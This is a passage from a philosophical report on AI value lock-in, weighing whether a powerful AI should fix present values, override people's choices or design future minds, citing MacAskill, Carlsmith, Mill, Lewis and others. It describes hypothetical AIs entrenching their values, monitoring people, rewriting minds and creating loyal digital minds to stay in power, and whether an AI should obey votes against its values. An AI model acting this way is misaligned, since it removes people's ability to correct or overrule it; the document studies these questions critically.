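Even an exactly copied AI's values can shift as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AI's are too, new experiences might change them. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, give each the arguments in a different order and let them debate. Copies that knew less could question those that knew more, and check whether they had abandoned a rule the original never wanted broken. If some argument kept causing trouble, the institution could keep its AIs away from it, or even stop doing philosophy altogether. But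 an AI that avoided arguments to protect its values could hardly claim that those values tracked a moral truth.

To survive, the institution would need uncontested military and economic power. Its own AIs would do all the essential work, so a human strike or mutiny could not bring it down. It would have the resources to have an AI watch every person, but the authors think it could probably manage with less. It might only have to stop people from building hugely destructive weapons and from leaving for parts of space it did not yet govern.

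The authors are confident about storing values and resisting attack, but less sure that designers could give AIs the intended values and rule out every source of drift. They think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. An encounter with aliens could end that stability. Staying stable for only millions of years would be easier, because the institution could stay on Earth and give up technological progress. The authors warn that if AIs have moral standing, treating them this way might be a moral catastrophe. A well-meaning AI would have to count that as a drawback.

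Hanson (2022) questioned an earlier version of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He wrote that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. He was also sceptical that one AI would suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else and take over. The resets in *AGI and Lock-in* help answer the first doubt, since no city has ever been able to bring back its founders and ask them what they meant. The answer to the second is weaker. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not need a sudden leap by one AI, because most of the world's powers could agree to set up the institution, but they assume the institution would be dominant and do not show that this would happen.

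MacAskill returned to the subject in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He looked for events that could easily have gone otherwise and that would predictably affect how good the future is for a large part of civilisation's lifetime. He argued that such events could exist even though society has always been in flux, comparing it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable until the ball settles into a slot. Past rulers died, could not choose the next generation's values and could not set up institutions that reliably served their goals after their deaths. AI might remove all of these limits. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Two countries could build AIs that enforced a treaty between them indefinitely. A government could design new minds that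 liked the regime, and a believer could edit their own mind so that no evidence would ever shake their faith.

MacAskill was not confident that any of this would happen, but he expected the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century. His paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, leaving people little time to think about decisions that are hard to reverse. A dictatorship could preserve obedience with the same techniques a benevolent AI would use to protect freedom. So if it is plausible that an AI could prevent the loss of good values, it is also plausible that an AI could make bad values permanent.

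### What the AI may do to prevent the loss

Even if an AI could prevent the loss, its means might be wrong, and how wrong depends on how much the AI tries to control. On a broad version of the claim, the AI is allowed to hold all future minds to present values. It could pull people out of the simulation, restore free institutions among the descendants and, if nothing else worked, rewrite the murder-lovers. On a narrow version, the AI is allowed to block grave harm to people who do not want it, but must otherwise leave minds alone.

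A consequentialist can defend the broad version by arguing that if millions of years of value depend on what happens now, the distress of the people who resist may seem small in comparison. But colonial powers used similar reasoning when they took land from people they thought were wasting it, and anyone sure that their own values are better can do the same. Even people who would set aside moral constraints when enough is at stake should ask for evidence that the loss would be enormous, and there is little such evidence in the cases of the simulation and the descendants.

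The narrow version needs much less justification. Carlsmith gives the example of Bob, who likes to murder. If Bob is about to gain power, people may try to control him, because liberal tolerance has never been "a blank check". The victims' own wishes support the intervention, so the AI does not have to show that its values are better than everyone else's. But it has to decide what counts as grave harm. It may also have to watch people closely, because a person can commit a murder with a kitchen knife, while building a weapon that could topple a world government takes materials and time.

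### The harm principle and the willing victims

John Stuart Mill gave the narrow version its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). His harm principle allows society to use power over adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. An adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. People may also do things that affect others who take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent".

Under this principle, the AI may argue with the adults in the simulation but may not unplug them, since they harm nobody else. Mill did not apply the principle to children, so the AI may do more on their behalf. It could make sure they learn about the physical world and can leave when they grow up.

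The descendants are harder to judge, because their group decides what each member does. Anyone who objects to the work or household assigned to them is an unwilling victim, and the AI may protect that person. Mill also held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should not be binding, since it gives up the freedom that justifies letting people make their own choices. An AI that followed him could stop the group from keeping members who change their minds, but it could not force free institutions on those who were content.

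In the murder case, the AI may protect children and anyone the Dark Lords missed. But if the willing adults' consent counts, the harm principle gives the AI no reason to stop them from killing one another. The AI still would not have to create new people for them to kill, as in McCabe's third option, because a duty not to interfere doesn't require it to help.

If the AI dismissed the consent as unfree because the Dark Lords put the desire there, it could also dismiss the murder-lovers' refusal to be cured, since the same tampering may lie behind it. The AI would then be deciding which of people's wishes are really their own, although the narrow version was supposed to leave their minds alone. Mill thought it right to hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. The AI could similarly delay each killing until it was sure the victim understood and still agreed.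 This would save people whose wish was confused or fleeting, but not the murder-lovers, who would know exactly what they were agreeing to.

The AI could also adopt a rule that nobody can validly consent to being killed for someone else's pleasure. It could then stop the murders without judging whose desires are genuine. It also wouldn't have to alter anyone's mind to prevent harm, which would need a separate defence. The rule is easier to defend than the broad claim because it covers one irreversible act and applies to everyone. But it goes beyond Mill, since it protects people's lives against their own considered wishes. Anyone who thinks the AI should stop the murders even when the victims are willing has to accept at least this much of the broad claim.

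### Locking something in to prevent a worse lock-in

A group can also do grave harm by permanently imposing its values on later generations. To prevent this, an AI might itself have to make some rules permanent. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some stability may be necessary to permanently rule out the lock-in of bad values. MacAskill, quoted by Hanson in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, called this "the lock-in paradox". He thought that without such rules, the ideologies that produced the greatest military powers would eventually suppress all the others. Under such a rule, the descendants could live as communally as they liked but could not make it impossible for later generations to leave.

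Hanson replied that a central power strong enough to regulate competition is itself dangerous. Competition might make values converge in the long run, but he guessed that they would converge much faster under such a regulator. He suspected that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose in competition. According to a commenter's summary of his views in *robin hanson and i talk about ai risk*, Hanson also worries that the natural way to prevent value drift is not to settle other stars for the next billion years.

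Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest making an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later people could still change the rules. This answers part of Hanson's objection, but only if the AI would obey a vote that went against its own values.

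## The case for leaving values open: moral error, progress and diversity

Whether an AI should obey a vote against its own values depends partly on how likely those values are to be wrong. If they are right, the AI loses something by giving way. But if they are wrong and it never gives way, even a kind AI with kind makers could keep the mistake in place for millions of years, and the people who notice it will have no power to correct it.

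### Why present values are probably wrong somewhere

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, Williams (2015) gave two arguments that his own society was doing something terrible without knowing it. He used "moral catastrophe" to mean serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility.

Williams first argues from history. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still crucified people and kept slaves. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained. Hundreds of generations have believed they had the right values. Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation was the first to find them ordinary. He thought it naive to assume his generation was so special.

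The second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about which beings matter, what harms them, how to punish criminals, or how much it owes to strangers and to later generations. On many issues it can err in either direction, for instance by fighting too many foreign wars or too few. Suppose someone is 95% confident that their society avoids catastrophe on each of 15 independent issues. The chance that it avoids catastrophe on all of them is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so this person should think it more likely than not that at least one catastrophe is under way.

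The result depends on how the issues are related. The chance that all 15 judgements were right would be 95% if they had to be right or wrong together, but only 25% if the possible mistakes all excluded one another. Williams considered 46% too generous, because a full list would have far more than 15 items and some of the mistakes do exclude each other, such as punishing the same criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently.

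Past societies disagreed with one another and with the present about slavery, war and the position of women, so most of them must have been wrong about something. That gives every society a reason to doubt its own values, though it does not show that later societies are better than earlier ones. Because this argument from history relies only on disagreement, people today can make it without trusting their own values enough to say that the Romans were wrong, so it does not undermine itself.

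Williams counted both factual and moral mistakes, so his argument is strongest against an AI that keeps its makers' opinions. An AI that keeps only the question its makers were trying to answer could correct many of their mistakes, but it could not find a mistake in the question itself.

Williams was writing for fellow moral realists, but someone who rejects realism can still accept much of what he says if they expect that learning more and thinking longer would lead them to give up some of their opinions.

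It is hard to guard against each possible mistake separately, because precautions against one often increase the risk of another. Williams recommended two general precautions. A society should try to discover its mistakes sooner, and it should stay flexible enough to correct them. He gave the Corwin Amendment as a warning. The US Congress passed it in 1861 to try to prevent a civil war, but too few states ratified it. It would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the matter. Williams argued that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might turn out to be wrong. A dominant AI that enforced the same rule would be worse, because later generations could not overturn the rule even by war.

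Mill had made the related argument in *On Liberty* that people who silence an opinion because they are certain it is false treat their own certainty as proof. His example was the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered one of the best and most enlightened rulers in history. Marcus persecuted the Christians because he believed they endangered society. Like the AI in this report's main case, he was powerful and meant well.

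Mill accepted that rulers have to act on some opinion, but he thought people could be confident in an opinion only as long as others remained free to attack it. An AI that rewrote the murder-lovers' values would lose that check. Mill also wanted people to try different ways of living so that others could see the results. The descendants who tested life without individual freedom in trial communities were doing what he recommended, although he would have hated their conclusion.

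In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill extended this idea to all of civilisation. He called for a morally exploratory world, in which many cultures and political systems exist side by side and people can argue freely and move between societies. The aim is to give better ideas a good chance of winning, which assumes that they tend to win under these conditions.

### Does change only look like progress?

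Nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, as Carlsmith pointed out in reply to Hanson. The murder-lovers could look back on the Dark Lords' reprogramming as the moment when humanity came to understand murder, and the descendants could write a history in which liberty was a long mistake that careful study corrected. So our approval of the end of slavery and the growth of women's rights may not show that values tend to improve when people are free to change them.

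Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies this objection to people who hold modern liberal values, and offers several explanations for the spread of those values that don't involve moral insight. Chance may have played a large part. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, people today might approve of authoritarian rule. Liberal societies may have spread because they did better economically after industrialisation, in which case the trend could stop once human labour no longer has economic value. Or countries may have conformed in order to trade and avoid war.

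Pressure to conform can change sincere beliefs too. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

The record also looks worse by some moral standards than by others. Total utilitarians want the sum of everyone's wellbeing to be as large as possible. Forethought points out that they might regard the shift to small families as an enormous loss, because more than a billion people might now live in the United States if American women had gone on having at least four children each. Anyone who cares about animals has to count factory farming against the record too, since it did not exist in 1900.

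Later approval of a change in values is therefore weak evidence that the change was progress, and an AI judging such a change needs other evidence. This doesn't show that the abolition of slavery was mere drift rather than progress.

One such sign is that the change removed a contradiction. Americans who declared all men equal and kept slaves could see, by their own standards, that they had to change either their belief or their practice. But consistency doesn't guarantee good values. Some defenders of slavery removed the contradiction by giving up the claim about equality, and a person who loves murder can also be perfectly consistent.

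Better information is more promising, because people on both sides of a moral dispute usually agree that knowing the facts is better. By this test the Dark Lords brought no progress, since nobody learned anything from them. The test is less useful when everyone already knows the facts. Forethought expects AI advisers to clear up many factual disputes and obvious errors of reasoning, but doubts that people would then agree. Its essay compares people who reflect on morality to walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

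A third test is whether the people affected by a change had a say in it. Those who suffer under a practice can often see what is wrong with it before those who benefit do. Forethought credits much past progress to groups that protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens and people who do not yet exist can't do this. Engineers could also design digital minds that enjoy being servants and never complain, although their servitude might still be bad. In many moral disputes, such as the one over animals, the two sides disagree about who counts.

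The uncomfortable result of these tests is that the descendants who rejected freedom have the best claim to progress, though their children had no say. The people in the simulation have a weaker claim because they moved there gradually, without settling any argument, although they may have learned what such a life is like. An AI that takes these tests seriously has to treat the descendants' rejection of freedom as some evidence that it values freedom too highly.

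### When is it worth waiting?

If reflection might improve people's values and drift might ruin them, an AI has to compare how likely each is. The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from any study.

Suppose the values people hold now have a probability of 0.3 of being right. If people keep their values open and reflect, they will find the right ones with probability 0.6, unless drift spoils the process first. Call the probability of that *d*. Fixing present values succeeds with probability 0.3, and waiting succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − *d*). Waiting is better when

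0.6 × (1 − *d*) > 0.3,

which is true whenever *d* is below 0.5. So waiting can be the better choice even if drift has a 40% chance of ruining everything. More generally, if present values are right with probability *p* and undisturbed reflection succeeds with probability *r*, waiting is better when *d* is below 1 − *p*/*r*.

The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Waiting is better if *d* is below |
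|---|---|
| As above | 0.50 |
| Present values are right with probability 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Present values are right with probability 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Civilisation has a 10% chance of ending during the wait | 0.44 |
| Mistaken values are worth half as much as the right ones, and values spoiled by drift are worth nothing | 0.19 |
| Mistaken values and values spoiled by drift are both worth half as much as the right ones | 0.50 |

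The last two rows differ only in how bad drift is. If drift leads to something much worse than an ordinary moral mistake, as Yudkowsky feared when he argued that value is fragile, the AI should accept only a small risk of it. If drift merely replaces one set of flawed values with another, as Hanson thinks has happened throughout history, the AI has much less to lose by waiting.

The 0.6 probability that reflection succeeds may also be too high. Forethought considers it unlikely that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, even under good conditions. If moral realism is true, the correct view might seem so alien that people would not want to follow it. If it is false, people would have no obvious reason to converge on detailed questions, such as which experiences are best. If reflection has only a 0.3 probability of succeeding, waiting is never better in this example,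 however small the risk of drift.

The calculation assumes that present values can be wrong. If "right" means whatever people approve of now, *p* is 1 and there is nothing to gain by waiting. The calculation also treats the choice as all or nothing. An AI that could recognise drift early might leave values open and step in only when needed, which would lower *d*, but it would have to tell drift from progress. The calculation also leaves out any wrong the AI would do to the people it overrides, which is a further reason to wait.

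### How values change, and how badly people foresee it

Nobody has measured *d*, but psychologists have studied how much people expect their values to change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) recruited 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 through the website of a French television programme and asked how important ten basic values, such as success and security, were to them. Some participants then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that people of a given age predicted with the changes that people ten years older remembered, for example 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' memories.

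At every age, people predicted less change in their values than the older group remembered. The standardised effect was −0.46, where zero would mean no gap. The gap was smaller for personality (−0.14, in a sample of 7,519) and for preferences such as favourite food or music (−0.19, in a sample of 7,130). Among participants aged 50 and over, the gap in values was still −0.34.

The older participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a separate study that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The correlation between those two tests was 0.52, where a higher figure means less change. In their own study, present personality had a correlation of 0.51 with remembered personality and 0.65 with predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little.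 However, the two studies used different questionnaires, and the researchers did not make this check for values.

The psychology writer Jarrett (2013) raised another problem in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, which is that people may expect to change without knowing in which direction. A woman who might come to care either more or less about success could reasonably predict no change, since that is her best single guess. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking 1,163 people how much they would change overall, but not in what way, and still found the gap. But that question was about people's whole character rather than their values. Even if Jarrett is right, guessing that one's values will stay the same is no reason to forbid them from changing, as an AI with fixed values might.

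Jarrett also wondered whether people make the same mistake about others. In *Belief in a Favorable Future*, Rogers et al. (2017) found that people expect others to come round to their own views. They asked 254 Americans about nine topics, including abortion, climate change, basketball and mobile phones. Depending on the topic, between 64% and 91% predicted that opinion would move towards their own position. Among those who wanted abortion to be easier to obtain, 91% expected more Americans to favour easier access in 20 years, compared with 47% of those who wanted it to be harder.

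In a second survey, Rogers et al. asked 824 people in China, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom whether most of their fellow citizens would be on the left, on the right or in the middle in 20 years. About 62% predicted that most would share their own position, compared with about 33% expected from random guessing. The effect was clear in every country except the Netherlands. In an experiment with 277 people, some participants wrote about why a sensible person might share their choice of phone system, and others wrote about why a sensible person might choose the other one. In the first group, 85% expected their own choice to win, compared with 70% in the second.

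These studies covered decades at most, and many of the questions were about opinions and tastes that have little to do with what people value for its own sake. Still, they suggest that people choosing values for an AI would underestimate how often it would later have to override someone, because they would probably expect to keep their values and others to come to share them. They would probably be surer of this the more objective they thought those values were.

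Values around the world have not moved in one direction. The World Values Survey covered about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and countries moved further apart on 27 of its 40 questions about values. The spread between countries more than doubled on whether homosexuality is justifiable. Between the first surveys and the most recent ones, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. The widest gap opened between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while countries in the same region became more alike. The divergence has slowed, and some of it may reflect different beliefs about the facts. But the results make it harder to assume that the world is gradually agreeing on one set of human values that an AI could safely adopt.

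### What moral diversity is good for

Lasting moral disagreement might be good. Some people value moral diversity for its own sake, much as others value the variety of species. Taken literally, this view implies that a world with a few people who love murder is in one respect better than a world with none. Someone who wants variety only among decent values avoids that conclusion but has to say which values are decent, and an AI with fixed values would readily decide that by its own values.

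Diversity is easier to defend by its effects. One of these is moral trade, in which people with different values make a deal that each side thinks improves the world. In an example from Forethought, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people who want a comfortable human society could keep the Milky Way, while utilitarians settle the other galaxies and fill them with as much happiness as possible. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted.

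Trade could also settle the simulated-lives case without overriding anyone's values. The people in the simulation need computers and energy. Those who care about the physical world want forests, coastlines and room to live in them. The first group could build its machines in places the second does not care about, in exchange for leaving the rest of the planet alone. An AI that pulled everyone out of the simulation would prevent a deal that gives both sides most of what they value.

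Such deals work best between people who want different things. Two groups that both value worship but serve different gods may have little to offer each other, while either could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Bargaining also invites threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she can threaten to mistreat many animals unless he pays her. Forethought warns that if suffering counts for more than happiness, even a few threats carried out could cancel most of the value of the future. Voting does not solve the problem, because a majority can ban things that matter little to it and a great deal to a minority. An AI that obeyed every vote would therefore not protect moral trade.

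Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses simple models to estimate how many people should hold power after AI has transformed the world. In the first model, two groups want vast resources. "Bodhisattvas" are strongly committed to the correct values, and "rivals" want the resources for something incompatible. Everyone else is easily satisfied and leaves distant galaxies to these two groups. The future achieves a share *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, where *B* and *R* are the numbers of bodhisattvas and rivals.

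If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, a single ruler picked at random has a 0.01% chance of being a bodhisattva. With 100 powerholders, the expected share of value is about 1%, and with 10,000 it is about 43%. With more powerholders it levels off at 50%, because each extra person is as likely to be a rival as a bodhisattva. Nobody knows how common bodhisattvas are, and the essay's estimates run from one person in four to one in a million.

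The second model concerns goods that everyone values a little. Suppose each person values money spent on a shared good a thousandth as much as money spent on a private project. Nobody would pay for the shared good on their own. But if at least 1,000 people agree to contribute equally, each gets back at least as much as they gave up. Goods that people value less need more contributors, so adding powerholders keeps bringing benefits until there are about a million.

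Diversity can also help people find their mistakes. A dictator surrounded by flatterers and obedient AIs may never hear a good objection, whereas ten or a hundred powerful people who disagree can challenge one another. A larger group is more likely to include someone who champions a rare view containing an insight everyone else has missed. Forethought thinks this could justify having as many as 10,000 powerholders, but that beyond that number somebody would probably be using AI to search through unusual moral views anyway.

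But a larger group of powerholders is also more likely to include someone who wants to destroy what others value, or who is reckless enough to threaten it. If one person in a million is like this, a group of a million has about a 63% chance of containing at least one. This matters only if a single person could do such damage, which Forethought considers unlikely. Taken together, the models give an ideal number of powerholders between 10,000 and a million. The essay's best guess is higher, partly because the models leave out fairness and the illegitimate ways in which small groups seize power. The models also assume that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random, which is unlikely for a small group that has taken power together. The exact numbers are unreliable, but the estimated benefits of going from one ruler to many are large.

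An AI that imposed one fixed set of values would resemble the single ruler. Its makers could give it a compromise between many people's values, which would preserve some of the gains from trade. But if nobody could later change the compromise, a new insight would have no effect unless the compromise already allowed for it.

### Values that would end diversity

Some people want everyone to share their values. If diversity is useful because it exposes mistakes, even these people deserve a hearing, since they might be right. They can live by their values and try to persuade others. But if they begin to silence or rewrite those who disagree, they are destroying the diversity that justified tolerating them. The AI then has a reason to block them, but no similar reason to change their minds.

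A group can also take over without coercing anyone, which is a harder problem. Forethought notes that people who save more and have more children may eventually control most of the world's wealth and make up most of its population. If the AI limits their growth, it interferes with people who have attacked nobody, but if it does nothing, diversity may still disappear. The AI could compromise by guaranteeing each minority enough land and resources to continue, whatever its share of the population.

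If an AI may stop a conquering group to protect diversity, for the same reason it may not hold all future minds to its own values, since that would also end diversity.

In the murder case, the Dark Lords have made everyone love murder, so nobody disagrees about it any more. An AI that valued diversity would want some people to hate murder again, if only to restore disagreement. It could offer to reverse the change for anyone willing. If nobody accepted, it would have to change someone's values against their will or raise children who had never loved murder.

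## Authority over minds that do not yet exist

Raising children who have never loved murder seems much gentler than changing adults against their will. A newborn child of two murder-lovers has no opinion about murder, so an AI that teaches the child to hate it doesn't override any wish of the child's. The parents may have a separate objection. The same reasoning applies to digital minds that the AI designs from scratch. It is hard to see whom the AI wrongs if nobody yet exists whose values it could override.

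If this reasoning is sound, an AI could obey every rule against blocking and rewriting people and still ensure that, after a century or so, hardly anyone disagreed with it. It would only have to make sure that each new generation started with the values it preferred and wait for the older people to die.

### C. S. Lewis and the Conditioners

C. S. Lewis (1943), in *The Abolition of Man*, argued that this kind of power would make one generation the master of all later ones. He examined the phrase "man's conquest of nature" using the examples of the aeroplane, the radio and contraception. People who own aeroplanes can refuse to carry others, or can bomb them. Contraception lets living people decide whether later people exist and, if used for selective breeding, what those people are like. Lewis concluded that humanity's supposed power over nature is power that some people hold over others.

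Each generation has some power over the next, and each weakens the power of earlier ones by rebelling against tradition. If one generation could give its descendants any character it chose, this balance would end. Later people might own wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how the machines would be used. Lewis called the people who made these choices the Conditioners, and imagined a few hundred of them ruling billions.

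Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young, so Lewis had to explain what would be new about the Conditioners. First, they would succeed. The philosopher John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no taste for poetry, but real mothers, nurses and children were too stubborn for such plans. Second, their motive would be different. Older teachers believed in an objective moral order, which Lewis called the Tao, and thought it bound them as much as their pupils. Lewis compared a Roman father who sincerely tells his son that it is sweet to die for one's country to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. He thought a father who doesn't believe it, but finds patriotic sons useful, was more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

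The Conditioners do not believe in the Tao. They regard conscience as a psychological mechanism and must decide whether their descendants should have one. They can't decide this by asking what duty requires, because "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." They might instead try to give everyone the things most people like, such as food, art and long lives. Lewis answered that people do not all like the same things, and that someone who no longer believes in duty has no reason to work hard for posterity. The Conditioners would have only their impulses left, and their descendants would live well only if kind impulses happened to be the strongest. He concluded that rule over others is tyranny unless it rests on a belief in objective value.

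An AI with fixed values would have the Conditioners' power but would not slide into acting on impulse, because it would never step outside its values to ask whether to keep them. The people who built it would face that question instead. If they gave it a morality that they believed also bound them, they might count as grown birds. But Lewis also described the Tao as growing like a tree, with new branches as circumstances change, and an AI that applied one version of it forever would stop that growth.

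### Alice and Bob

In *On the Abolition of Man*, another essay in his series on control, Carlsmith takes this argument seriously because he thinks people alive today could end up in roughly the Conditioners' position. Even in a worldwide vote on the values of the future, the voters would be few compared with the people who would live with the result. He accepts that if there is an objective morality, people who ignored it might do something terrible, and people who followed it could have an authority that preference alone can't give. But someone can accept such a morality without forcing it on others, just as Christians can believe that everyone needs their faith and still reject inquisitions.

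Most of his reply concerns what follows if there is no objective morality. Lewis made that possibility sound dreadful, but it could still be true. If a ruler without objective values is a tyrant, pretending to have them does not free his subjects. By Lewis's argument, if there is no Tao, every parent and teacher is also a minor tyrant, along with the Conditioners. Whatever the Roman father teaches his son about dying for Rome would come from the father's own will, even if he teaches that it is foolish.

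Carlsmith thinks part of the mistake is to treat creating a mind like altering one. In a new version of the boulder example from his reply to Hanson, the boulder will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips, unless someone diverts it to create Bob, who loves joy and beauty and would be very glad to exist. Diverting the boulder is quite different from breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and altering her brain until she loves joy, because in that case Alice already exists and does not want the change.

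On the Conditioners argument, Bob is still a slave because someone else decided what he would want. Carlsmith responds by imagining giving Bob a machine that can make either paperclips or joy. Bob's creator knows that Bob will receive the machine and creates him because he will use it to make joy. Yet Bob can think for as long as he likes, and he could make paperclips if he wanted to. He chooses joy because he loves it, and nobody threatens him or has given him an implant that shocks him when he thinks about paperclips.

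To test this, readers can imagine learning that a powerful being created them because they would pursue the goals they now have. They could still quit their jobs or join a circus. Their brains and surroundings would be the same as if nobody had planned them, so Carlsmith concludes that the plan does not make them less free. This is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be free even though their choices have causes. Those who reject compatibilism have to say that everyone whose character has causes is unfree, in which case the Conditioners are not to blame for that lack of freedom.

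Carlsmith argues that we can't limit our influence on young children to what their own values would endorse, because they have no finished values to consult. A parent who teaches a child to share can't first check whether the child is at heart a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, because there is probably no fact about that yet. Adults are also still being formed, through friendship, art and argument. If a parent or an AI stands back, other people or blind natural forces will shape them instead, and Carlsmith doubts that either automatically has a better claim to do so.

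He also argues that the Conditioners would have grounds for choosing. A woman who could make her descendants love cruelty has a reason not to, because they would fill the world with cruelty and she does not want that. She can openly base her choice on her present love of joy. But someone who loves paperclips could reason the same way, so this reply does not answer the symmetry objection.

Carlsmith concedes that training an AI system may be closer to operating on Alice than to creating Bob. The boulder creates Bob in one stroke, but training adjusts a system again and again, and along the way the system may acquire values that it does not want anyone to change. He also thinks it could be tyranny for a dictator to fill the future with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime, even if nobody had brainwashed the copies and they were glad to exist. He adds that creators may owe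 the minds they make resources and rights, even if those minds are content. He wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes irreversible choices of this kind.

A benevolent AI might do something uncomfortably close to what the dictator does in making his copies. In the simulated-lives case, it could fill the world with digital minds that all love forests, weather and the AI itself. Their values would be better than the dictator's, at least by the AI's standard, but they would be no more likely than his copies to turn against their ruler. Bob may be free to make paperclips, but if his creator made only people like Bob in order to stay in charge, their freedom would not protect them from its rule.

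### Can people complain about how they came to exist?

Another difficulty with any complaint from Bob is that he would never have existed if the boulder had not rolled towards his button. The philosopher Derek Parfit examined this difficulty, known as the non-identity problem, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and could have given that child a better start. The child she has can't say that waiting would have been better for him.

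Large policies have the same effect. If a society uses up its natural resources instead of conserving them, people meet different partners and conceive at different times. Eventually, nobody who suffers from the shortages would have lived under the other policy. Parfit did not think this made the policy acceptable, because he thought a choice could be objectionable even if it was worse for nobody who ever lived. But the objection can't be that the choice made life worse for the people who suffer from the shortages than it would otherwise have been.

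This affects some kinds of shaping more than others. If an AI had designed a digital mind with very different values, it would presumably have created a different mind, just as parents who choose a different embryo have a different child. But the murder-lovers' baby already exists, and will be the same person whether its parents or the AI raises it, so it could grow up and truthfully complain that the AI had made its life worse. The defence of creating Bob therefore does not cover upbringing, as Carlsmith recognises when he says that raising a child means interacting with an Alice who already exists.

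The non-identity problem can also weaken the AI's case for stepping in. Suppose the AI forces the descendants to keep free institutions for the sake of their great-grandchildren. Whether people choose their own households or the group assigns them will affect who has children with whom. Most of the great-grandchildren who grow up free would therefore never have existed in the unfree society, so the AI has not rescued them from it. It can still claim to have made the world freer and to have helped the children who were already alive.

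These considerations would leave created minds with no complaint only if an act had to make someone worse off to be wrong. Adam Bales's *Against Willing Servitude* (2024) rejects that principle with an everyday example. A husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table. He may do wrong even if neither of them ends up worse off. The paper also uses Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. Bales and Kavka both judge that the couple act wrongly, even if the child's life is better than no life.

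To explain why, Bales draws on an account by Doran Smolkin. Roughly, creators wrong a person if they bring that person into a life that lacks one of the central goods people need to flourish, such as autonomy. On this account, Bob has to show that his creator left him without autonomy, but not that he would have been better off if he had never existed. The argument about the joy machine was meant to show that he has plenty of autonomy.

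### Designers and the people they design

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought something could be wrong with Bob's position even if Bob makes his own choices. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he discussed parents who use genetic technology to give a child chosen traits. He worried less about whether the traits would be good than about the relationship between the designer and the child. Habermas thought growing children can look back critically on their upbringing, argue with their parents about it and free themselves from it, but can't do this with an intention that someone wrote into their genes before birth. They might find it harder to see themselves as the authors of their own lives, or to meet their designers as equals. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, since parents can safely assume the child would agree.

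The contrast is easy to doubt. A gene that helps with music doesn't make anyone practise the piano, and a teenager can be as angry about chosen genes as about compulsory lessons. People can't argue with genes they got by chance, either. Habermas could answer that those genes aren't part of anyone's plan, whereas a child who carries out a parent's plan may come to feel that the result is partly the parent's.

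His view also depends on ordinary parents being rather bad at shaping their children as they want. A superintelligent AI might predict how a child would respond to every story, friend and punishment, and then arrange a childhood that led to the values it preferred. It could even plan the child's rebellion as part of this. If it could do so reliably, upbringing would raise the same worry as genetic design, and children's stubbornness, which C. S. Lewis was grateful for, would no longer limit control over their values.

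Choosing among embryos is a milder case than editing genes. The parents alter nobody, and the child they choose would not exist if they had chosen differently. Habermas's worry is also weaker here, since the parents can only pick among embryos produced by chance, though the child still owes a trait to someone's plan. But suppose the AI ran every fertility clinic in the simulation and always favoured embryos that were slightly more likely to enjoy the outdoors. One generation would hardly change, but after a hundred, if genes have enough influence on such tastes, the simulation might be empty. It would be hard to name anyone the AI had harmed, yet it would have steered a whole people away from the life they had chosen without asking any of them.

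### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights only as the adults they will become. A six-year-old can't choose a career or a spouse, but adults can violate the child's future right to choose by removing the options before the child grows up. Feinberg discussed Amish parents who wanted to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. An education that prepares children only for Amish farm life makes it hard for them to live any other way. Feinberg thought that education should instead leave them with as many opportunities as possible.

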